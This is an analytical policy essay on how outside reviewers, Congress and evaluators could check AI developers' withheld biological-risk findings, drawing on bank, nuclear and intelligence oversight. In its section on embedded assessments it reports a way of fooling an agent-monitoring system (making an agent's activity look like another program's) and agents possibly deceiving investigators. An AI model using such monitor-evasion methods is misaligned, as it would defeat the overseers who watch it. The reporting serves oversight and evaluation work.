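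Congress may not settle these questions soon. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Both federal bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before the next Congress begins in January, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

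### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Banks are private companies, but officials have been able to read their files whenever they like for well over a century. Federal examiners can investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They don't have to suspect wrongdoing or obtain a subpoena first. The law requires an on-site examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the largest have examiners working with them all year.

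Nuclear plants are an even closer match for an AI developer with dangerous technical knowledge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating plants. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and safety checks. Staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Several AI developers have recently promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but nuclear inspectors' access is required by regulation.

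The commission must also report to Congress each year on "abnormal occurrences", the legal term for events that are significant for public health or safety. Congress thus learns regularly about private companies from their regulator, without inspecting them itself. A similar rule for AI could require the regulator to tell a committee promptly whenever a test changed the assessment of a model's biological capabilities, even if nobody had been harmed.

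Inspection can still fail when inspectors are too timid. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them. Depositors knew little about this because bank examination results are normally confidential.

AI developers also differ legally from banks and nuclear plants, which need a charter or licence to operate and so accept inspection as a condition of doing business. Courts have allowed inspections without a warrant in a few heavily regulated industries, but they might not add AI to the list just because Congress wants them to. A careful law would let a developer challenge an unreasonable demand before a neutral judge, perhaps with a very short deadline.

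The FRONTIER Act would create a modest equivalent of a licence. A large developer could not build or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement about its ownership and paying a fee. The statement would contain no information about biology, but having to file it would make it harder for a company to argue that it had never agreed to federal oversight.

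## Do companies misreport danger differently from agencies?

Even a reviewer with full access to a developer's files has to decide which mistakes to look for. Intelligence agencies have a long record of slanted findings, and historians know a good deal about the reasons. AI developers have a much shorter record, and the people who distrust them disagree about whether they exaggerate biological danger or play it down.

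### What agencies gain from a slanted finding

Officials whose budget depends on a threat can benefit from exaggerating it. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence repeatedly estimated a larger Soviet missile force than the CIA did, and the Air Force stood to receive many of the weapons Congress would buy in response. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, the agencies' joint estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers.

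Agencies can also benefit from making a threat look smaller. In 1967 CIA analysts wanted to count part-time militia among the enemy forces in Vietnam. The US military command in Saigon resisted, partly because a much higher total would have undermined the Johnson administration's claims of progress. The CIA eventually accepted the military's lower count.

Agencies sometimes keep secrets to avoid embarrassment. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians, because the plane had been testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

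So agencies, like companies, have reasons to overstate danger and reasons to understate it. The clearer difference is that an agency assessing a foreign weapon is usually reporting on something another government made, while an AI developer is reporting on its own product.

### The case that companies exaggerate

A warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is capable. A model that can help an expert team with a weapon can probably help a drug company too, so the warning may impress customers and investors more than an advertisement would. Exaggerating the danger could also help a large developer obtain rules that it can afford to follow but a start-up can't.

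President Trump made a broader version of this accusation in September 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026), he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and criticised AI executives who wanted regulation. But he was talking about AI taking over the world, not biological weapons, and his main worry was that regulation would slow the United States in its competition with China.

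Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its aim was "not alarmism". It described biological misuse of AI as unlikely but potentially very serious, and said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It also reported a result that a company could have left out if it only wanted its model to sound dangerous. In a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants, access to Claude made no detectable difference.

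Anthropic was similarly restrained in September 2026, when it disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the cases were not evidence that such threats were imminent. But the company used them to argue for checking users' institutions and retaining their data, so the disclosure also supported policies it wanted.

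Another reply is that warnings cost money. The filters on Claude Fable 5 can turn away biologists with legitimate questions, some of whom would have been paying customers. This is reasonable, but the same filters make vetted access to the unfiltered model more valuable.

### The case that companies play danger down

A developer that finds its model has crossed a danger threshold may have to delay the release, pay for stronger security or turn away customers. Meanwhile, a competitor may release a similar model. The finding also creates a legal risk, because if someone later used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would want to show that the company knew what the model could do.

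The developer also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. An employee can reach a convenient verdict without falsifying anything, perhaps just by giving slightly more weight to the model's failures than to its successes.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, partly supports this suspicion. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies could also redact trade secrets from their public safety reports, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

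OpenAI's best reply is in the same blueprint, which would require yearly independent audits, protect employees who report safety failures, and deny developers blanket immunity from liability. A company that planned to hide alarming results would take a considerable risk by asking for these measures.

Anthropic said that Mythos 5 can help well-resourced attackers but falls short of the higher threshold. A company that wanted to seem both impressive and safe enough to do business with would probably say something similar. An honest company would say the same if its model fit that description. Readers therefore can't tell from motives whether the statement is true, although motives do affect how much weight they should give it.

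### How far should an announcement change a reader's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, can make this more precise. All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 new models, 20 give serious uplift, so the probability that a particular model does is 0.2 before a reader hears anything about it. The developer tests the model and either announces a danger or stays silent.

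Suppose a careful developer announces a true danger with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. It will make 16 announcements about the 20 dangerous models and 8 about the 80 others. The probability that an announcement is true is:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67

Now suppose the developer likes to advertise, and announces a danger with probability 0.4 when there is none. It will make the same 16 true announcements but 32 false ones, so an announcement raises the reader's belief that the danger is real only to 0.33.

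A developer's silence is also evidence about the danger. The careful developer stays silent with probability 0.2 when the danger is real and 0.9 when it is not, so its silence lowers the reader's belief that the danger is real to 0.05. If a developer suppresses bad news, its probabilities of staying silent might rise to 0.6 and 0.95, and its silence would lower that belief only to 0.14.

| Invented developer | True announcements (20 dangerous models) | False announcements (80 others) | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
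|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Exaggerates | 16 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Suppresses | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Exaggeration mainly makes a developer's announcements less credible and hardly changes what can be inferred from its silence. Suppression makes silence less reassuring, but with these numbers the suppressing developer's announcements are exactly as credible as the careful developer's, because both are eight times as likely to announce a real danger as a false one. Believing that AI companies suppress bad news is therefore not, by itself, a reason to dismiss the bad news they do announce.

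Both exaggeration and suppression could affect what is reported about Mythos 5. Exaggeration is the main worry for the statement that the model helps well-resourced attackers, since this is an announcement of danger. The verdict that the model has not crossed CB-2 is closer to not reporting a danger, so suppression is more of a concern.

An outside reviewer can correct much of the exaggeration. Suppose a reviewer reads the files behind the exaggerating developer's 48 announcements and confirms 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A confirmed announcement would then be true with probability 0.82, compared with 0.33 for an announcement before review. This works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the company, because a reviewer who relied on the same experts might confirm the same false alarms.

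The example assumes that readers know how often each developer is wrong. They can roughly estimate this for an agency, because satellites eventually photographed the Soviet launchers. But nobody will build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, and a year without an attack might mean that the model was harmless, that the safeguards worked, or that nobody tried. Unless somebody examines the tests, people can argue for a long time about whether companies exaggerate or suppress evidence of danger.

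### A trial that outsiders can examine

The largest public trial of novices using AI in a biology laboratory produced a much less dramatic result than the developers' warnings might suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

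Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

People with AI did tend to get further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

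The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A reader who thought such a doubling had a probability of 0.2 should lower that only to about 0.14 after learning that the trial found no significant difference. This result is about as reassuring as silence from the hypothetical developer that suppresses bad news.

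So the trial neither refutes nor confirms what Anthropic says about Mythos 5. It tested models from mid-2025, and Mythos 5 appeared about ten months after the trial ended. Its participants were novices, whereas Anthropic's claim concerns well-resourced attackers. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from a model because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But newer models and more skilled users might do better and still not do well enough to matter.

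Anthropic got a more worrying result when it tested planning rather than laboratory work. In its 2025 trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude wrote much better plans than those with only the internet. The two results are compatible, since a model may be better at improving a document than at helping a beginner with physical work.

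The main advantage of Hong and colleagues' trial is that outsiders can examine how they ran it. For example, they lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI. They published the change and the reason for it, so readers can decide whether it matters. A developer could make a similar change in an unpublished trial without outsiders knowing.

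The funding is harder to interpret. The nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, paid for the trial. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The companies therefore helped fund a trial that made their models look less dangerous, which is some evidence against the charge that they exaggerate danger. A suspicious reader could reply that the result suits companies that sell those models to the public. The advance registration and blind assessment are better reasons to trust the trial than any guess about the funders' motives.

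### Lawsuits and competitors

Investors, customers and competitors can challenge a company in ways they can't challenge the CIA. Securities law, for example, forbids companies to mislead investors, even if their shares don't trade on a stock exchange. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its technology could do. A developer that fabricated a biological result to impress investors would risk similar charges.

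The law is weaker against silence than against misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue for a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule. They must show that the omission made something the company did say misleading. A developer that shelved an alarming test might therefore be safe from such a suit if it had said nothing related to the test. A verdict such as "not crossed" is also largely an opinion, so investors would struggle to prove it false.

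Investors also usually can't demand internal documents until a judge has found their case plausible, which is hard to show without the documents. The SEC can subpoena a company's files earlier, but its job is to protect investors, who can profit greatly from a dangerous model.

Ordinary lawsuits can uncover more, because discovery requires each side to hand over documents relevant to the case. A judge can restrict sensitive ones to lawyers and experts. Minnesota's lawsuit against the cigarette companies, settled in 1998, made millions of pages of their internal documents public. A company has no general right to withhold relevant evidence from the court the way the Air Force did in 1953, although the government could try to block the release of any classified results in the company's files.

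People can sue only after they have been harmed, so a lawsuit over a biological attack would probably produce the developer's test results only after the attack. Many cases also end in settlements that keep the documents private. Discovery may discourage a company from hiding results, but it is a poor way to warn the public in time.

Competitors can act sooner. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, although the tests looked for misaligned behaviour, not biological uplift. A competitor with its own biologists could run an uplift trial on any model it could buy, and might be glad to expose an exaggerated claim or a weak filter. It wouldn't need the original file because the trial would produce new evidence.

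A competitor would need Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos 5 without safeguards, and it might prefer not to challenge a claim that makes the whole industry's products seem powerful. Intelligence agencies check each other in a similar way, as the CIA did with the Air Force's missile estimates, though they all answer to the same president. Of the available checks, testing by competitors seems the most likely to reveal a mistake before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't currently cover the unreleased or restricted models that matter most.

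### The campaign for DNA screening

Companies' lobbying also provides some evidence of their motives. Many manufacturers of synthetic DNA already screen their customers and orders voluntarily. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make these checks compulsory and to require manufacturers to keep records of their orders.

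On a generous reading, the companies supported a sensible precaution. The full letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), describes the evidence about current threats as "genuinely mixed". Its signatories include Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. Executives of DNA manufacturers also signed, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, took as a sign that at least part of that industry welcomed regulation.

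A suspicious reader could say that AI companies were warning about a danger from their own products while asking a different industry to deal with it, since the letter contains no requests about AI models. The warning spread quickly. On June 24, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted it in a separate letter asking the White House science office about biosafety risks from AI.

Improve the News, a news summary site, carries a harsher version in *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk*, which asks whether the AI giants want to crush competition. DNA screening seems unlikely to do that, because their competitors sell AI models, not DNA. Large DNA manufacturers have a more obvious opportunity to shape the rules against smaller ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its own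 regulation, among the policy's challenges. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would help prevent capture and points out that several screening tools are free.

OpenAI's later lobbying weakens the charge that it wanted to divert attention from AI. In September it asked Congress to require testing and independent assessment of AI models (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). It also endorsed a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would place independent evaluators inside leading AI companies (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*). At the state level, it supported a bill requiring AI models to follow federal screening standards for biological threats (The Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

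Some of OpenAI's other requests would also help its business. It endorsed three federal bills that, according to Portfolio's *Új fronton lépett az OpenAI* (2026), aim to provide better biological data and common standards for AI research. One would have the Energy Department build a central system to make the data easier to obtain. OpenAI's Richard Johnson said the data and standards would make it possible to keep measuring models' abilities and biological risks. That may be true, but better data would also benefit companies that build AI for biology.

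Congress had not passed a law requiring DNA screening by mid-November. The White House issued a new policy on November 5, but it covers only recipients of federal life sciences funding, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The organisation wants Congress to combine the House and Senate bills into a law that covers every supplier.

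Screening DNA orders is probably worthwhile even if the AI companies have exaggerated the danger. The signatories say that support for it "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and scientists were worried about mail-order DNA long before chatbots existed. Because people can support screening whatever they think of AI, we can learn little from the campaign about whether a company's private test results are accurate.

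### OpenAI's money for oversight bodies

In August 2026 OpenAI offered democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (OpenAI, 2026) says the aim is to help them oversee how governments use AI in national security. Reviewers could try tools for examining the records behind a decision that AI had influenced. The offer includes no new right to inspect OpenAI itself.

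There is a good case for accepting. Small oversight staffs can't read everything an automated system produces, and OpenAI plans to make the tools work with other companies' models where feasible. It also promises that the institutions will keep control of their evidence and findings.

The case against is that some of these bodies may one day need to investigate OpenAI. By then their staff might depend on its software, know its employees and hope for more credits, which could make them gentler even without corruption. OpenAI would also gain potential customers and a reputation for supporting oversight, at a modest cost.

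When Senate Intelligence Committee staff investigated the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, they read the agency's files on computers that the CIA had supplied. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched the committee's part of the network. Given this risk, it would be unwise for an oversight body to use OpenAI's tools to investigate OpenAI, though it could use them to examine other organisations.

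## Who could read the evidence, and whose agreement would count?

Someone has to read a withheld finding before they can vouch for it. In Congress, the people who read the CIA's secrets include committee aides with security clearances. Cleared readers could not necessarily do the same job at an AI developer, because a clearance establishes only that the government trusts someone with secrets. It doesn't establish that they may see a particular document or that they would understand it.

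### What a clearance settles

Under Executive Order 13526, people normally need a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know to read a classified document. Investigators look into an applicant's debts, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record, but not their knowledge of virology.

Members of Congress don't need security clearances. The executive branch treats their election as sufficient, although House members must swear not to disclose classified information before they can see any. The aides who explain classified files to them go through the ordinary background investigation. The resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee bars its staff from classified material until they have a clearance and have agreed in writing to follow the committee's security rules.

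Nobody formally tests either of them for competence. The intelligence committees manage because they can hire former analysts who know how to read intelligence reports. A committee that obtained the five failed plans from Anthropic's biological scenario exercise would need someone who could tell whether a gap was fatal to a plan or one that a good postdoc would close in a week. Congress used to employ scientists to answer technical questions at its Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding the office in 1995.

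A clearance also gives no right to a company's files. A retired general with a top-secret clearance has no better claim to read Anthropic's trial transcripts than anyone else, and Anthropic can show them to a professor who has never held a clearance. The professor would need a clearance only to see results that CAISI had produced and officials had classified. Comparing those results with Anthropic's would therefore require permission from both the company and the government.

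| | Congressional committee | Outside reviewer at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the reader is trustworthy? | Voters, for members; government investigators, for staff | The reviewer's employer and the developer |
| What permits them to read the file? | Elected office, or a clearance and a need to know | A contract with the developer |
| Who checks that they would understand it? | Nobody formally, though committees hire specialists | Whoever chooses the reviewer |

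### Contracts, codenames and locked rooms

Organisations that test unreleased models have created their own substitutes for security clearance. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one of the more elaborate ones. METR checks new hires' backgrounds and references, then trains each person individually, using mock questioning to practise keeping information confidential. It sorts information into six levels. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which company made it, and even among themselves they call it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

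Some of the rules cover less obvious leaks. Staff should keep sensitive words out of calendar entries, because screens outside meeting rooms display the entries. They should avoid betting on prediction markets about anything they may know from work. They also shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since each denial narrows down which models it can access. Intelligence agencies refuse to confirm or deny the existence of records for much the same reason.

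Developers can add physical controls when the reviewer comes to them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list company-managed laptops, escorts, limits on taking notes away, and waiting periods before a reviewer can join a competitor. Other industries already use similar controls. In patent cases, for instance, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office and leave without a copy. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work lets a company show reviewers more at less risk, because it doesn't have to send passwords or documents over the internet.

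People who handle dangerous pathogens go through a different check. In the United States, the FBI screens anyone who will have access to agents and toxins that the government lists as especially hazardous. The law excludes several groups, including fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the US considers sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also assess each person's suitability and keep monitoring it.

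Unlike the clearance system, these rules require suitable education, training or experience. But they control access only to physical material, so someone whom the FBI has barred from handling it can still lawfully read about it. Congress could extend the FBI check to people who review withheld biological findings. This would suit foreign scientists better than a clearance, which the government rarely gives to non-citizens, but the developer would still decide who gets access to the findings.

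### Every reader is also a risk

Screening sometimes fails. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had a security clearance and kept working with anthrax bacteria for years after the attacks. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could bring the case to trial.

Intelligence agencies have had disastrous leaks too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of the agency's Soviet informants to Moscow, which executed at least ten of them. Those names could be used to harm only the people on the list, whereas a working biological method could be used to harm people with no connection to the leak.

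If each reader had, hypothetically, an independent 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five readers, 18% with 20, and 63% with 100. The Senate committee, which now has 17 members and a few dozen staff, is therefore a reasonable audience for an intelligence report but far too large for a transcript in which a model solves the hardest part of making a weapon.

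Most of that 1% probably comes from carelessness and theft rather than betrayal. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents it regards as near-misses. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive data ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A bug silently switched off the login page. An attacker found the server, asked an agent to reveal its access key, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its normal work also uses large amounts of computing.

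In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models systematically probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally left unpublished test results accessible, including some sensitive output from AI models. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never discovered it.

Nobody has suggested that biological material was involved. But an organisation that can query models without safeguards is an obvious target, and a thief with its credentials could ask the model new questions as well as read old answers. The developer could cancel the credentials, but it could do nothing about transcripts that had already been stolen.

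Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe the resulting trade-off. Access to technical information makes an audit more reliable but increases the security risk. Using the company's own staff reduces that risk but makes the auditors less independent. For a biological file, a sensible compromise is to let fewer people read the more dangerous pages. Twenty people could read the study design and the scores, while two or three read the transcripts in a locked room. If those few disagreed, they could bring in one more person to read the disputed passage.

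### Running the test again

A reviewer with access to an AI model can repeat the test behind a finding, but an intelligence committee usually can't reproduce the evidence it reads. A senator can read the transcript of a foreign minister's telephone call but can't make the minister repeat it. A reviewer with access to Mythos 5 could give the model the same virology questions and see whether it scored about 0.56 again. She could also write her own questions to see whether the model did well only on Anthropic's.

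If she runs the test herself, she doesn't have to trust Anthropic about the score, although she still has to trust that it gave her the right version of the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators of AI incidents likewise need to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

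Automated tests are much easier to repeat than human trials. Scores vary a little between runs, so a reviewer would need several, but they would take hours of computing rather than months. Hong and colleagues' human trial needed 153 people and eight weeks, and a biologist who has worked through a scenario can't approach it fresh again. For scenario exercises, the reviewer would mostly have to read what the original participants wrote.

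In biology, each new run can also produce another hazardous transcript that somebody must protect. And a repeat can confirm that the model gives the same answer without showing that the answer would work in a laboratory, which Anthropic itself could not establish for the designs that Mythos 5 produced. Still, repeating a run provides a partial check, which a committee relying on an agency's account of an intercept does not have.

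### How much did outside evaluators see in 2026?

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR did the first in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown flaws. In one, changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so the monitor ignored it. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's view that this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that people inside a company can find mistakes that outsiders would miss.

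The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in was shorter and more constrained. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions. Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The team could ask for data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. Hawley complained that the team couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

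OpenAI planned a two-day visit for Wijk and colleagues, then invited them back twice. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it added a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the unauthorised message board. Wijk and colleagues say they significantly expanded and revised their report after the return visits. If they had stopped after two days, their report would have been less detailed and based on the transcripts OpenAI first picked.

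Even then they couldn't read everything. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge they could not rule out deception by those agents. A biological file should be easier to read in full, because the plans from five teams of three would take experts days rather than years to read.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. Each sent one researcher, who was escorted and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

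The three weeks of work at Anthropic, the six days at OpenAI and the monitoring review did not examine biological findings. The outside reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in METR's *Updates* cover misalignment and automated research, not biology. Embedded work seems likely to stay focused on AI agents for a while. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, and that the first assessments will concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. He welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

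Biological evaluators get much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has tested models remotely, including versions without the usual refusals, as Charnock and colleagues note. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators, which carries out narrow reviews, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, and six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment staff.

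This difference exists because an evaluator can test whether a finished model can answer virology questions without working inside the company. But an evaluator with only remote access to the model can't check whether Anthropic interpreted its human trials fairly, and the CB-2 verdict depends heavily on those trials. METR's researchers may have permission to read the biological file, but they specialise in autonomous agents. SecureBio has the biological expertise but isn't allowed to read the file. The obvious remedy is for METR to bring a biologist, or for Anthropic to move SecureBio up a tier.

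### Who pays the reader?

A competent reader with full access can still lack independence from the company. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's scaling policy is stricter about outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who can't have financial ties to the company.

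Although METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits to analyse the data. Credits spent on the investigation are much less troubling than a fee, but an evaluator that can't afford the work without them still depends on the company's goodwill.

Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, disclosing conflicts of interest and making evaluators wait before taking a job with a company they assessed. They think banning everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical because too few people have the necessary expertise. That is a fair point about experts on AI agents, but it is weaker for biology, because most virologists have never worked for an AI company and a developer could find qualified people with no stake in the company.

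The public also needs to know how thorough a review was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly reports on one system.
- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the whole organisation.
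- AAL-3 takes still less for granted, but Brundage and colleagues don't think it is feasible yet.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

SecureBio's remote tests would probably be around AAL-1. An attestation about the whole biological file would need to be closer to AAL-2, with access to the trials as well as the model. Nobody should insist on AAL-4 before accepting a review, since the intelligence committees don't reach it either. The Reagan administration, for example, hid its arms sales to Iran from the committees for ten months.

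### Why the Senate committee is almost evenly split

The majority party has only one more seat than the minority on the Senate Intelligence Committee, whatever its margin in the full Senate, so one majority member who votes with the minority can change the result. The vice chair comes from the minority and runs the committee when the chair is absent, whereas on most committees another majority member does. The House committee usually gives the majority a larger margin and has no equivalent rule.

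This arrangement is useful when members of one party have a reason to reject a conclusion and accept it anyway. In January 2017, the intelligence agencies reported that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump. Republicans on the House committee disputed that Russia had preferred Trump, and Democrats defended the finding, so their positions told voters little about whether it was right. The Senate committee, under a Republican chair, reviewed the underlying intelligence and backed the agencies in April 2020. The Senate Republicans' support was harder to dismiss than the Democrats', but it didn't end the dispute, and officials in Trump's second administration have since attacked the assessment.

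An invented example shows how much harder. Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a model gives serious uplift, and two reviewers then read the file. One is inclined to believe such claims, and approves 90% of the true ones but also 50% of the false ones. The other is reluctant, and approves 60% of the true ones and only 5% of the false ones. If the reluctant reviewer approves, the probability that the claim is true becomes:

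(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

If both approve, and neither influences the other, it becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.108 / 0.128 = 0.84

| What the reviewers do | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Neither has read the file | 0.20 |
| Only the inclined reviewer reads it, and approves | 0.31 |
| Only the reluctant reviewer reads it, and approves | 0.75 |
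| Both approve | 0.84 |
| The inclined reviewer approves and the reluctant one refuses | 0.16 |
| Only the inclined reviewer reads it, and refuses | 0.05 |

The reluctant reviewer's approval accounts for most of the increase in probability. Without it, five reviewers inclined to approve would all have to do so independently to raise the probability above 0.75. This matters when every reviewer is a security risk, because approval from one well-chosen reluctant reviewer is stronger evidence than approval from four sympathetic ones, and one reviewer is much less likely to leak than four.

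A split verdict lowers the public's confidence in the claim only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.16. It can still be useful if the reviewers explain why they disagree, as the NSABB did over the bird flu papers. A refusal to approve is also very informative when it comes from a reviewer inclined to believe such claims.

The figure of 0.84 holds only if the reviewers judge independently. If both read only the developer's summary, they could miss the same omission. If the reluctant reviewer defers to the other's expertise, the second approval leaves the probability at 0.31. Each reviewer should therefore read the original evidence and write down a verdict before the two talk.

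### Whose disagreement would be useful?

Political parties are a poor guide to who would doubt a biological finding. Hawley and Blumenthal come from different parties but want the same federal testing programme, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both. A Republican and a Democrat who already worry about AI and both approve a warning are more like two inclined reviewers, who would raise the probability in the example only to 0.45. Including both parties is still worthwhile because an administration would find it harder to protect a company it favours. But their agreement can't support a biological finding as strongly as it sometimes supports an intelligence finding, at least until the parties take opposite sides.

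Rival developers have a stronger motive to find a mistake, and the staff and computers to look for one. But they are bad candidates for reading the file, because it may contain commercial secrets and because they may be happy for the public to believe that advanced AI is powerful. Letting them test the model would be better than showing them the documents.

The more useful divisions are among people who have already taken a position on AI and biology. Advocates of open models, which anyone can download, have a reason to doubt warnings, which strengthen the case for restricting downloads. So do researchers who think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, and laboratory biologists who believe practical skill matters far more than written advice. If a few of them read the evidence for Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers, and agreed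 with the statement, their agreement would be hard to dismiss.

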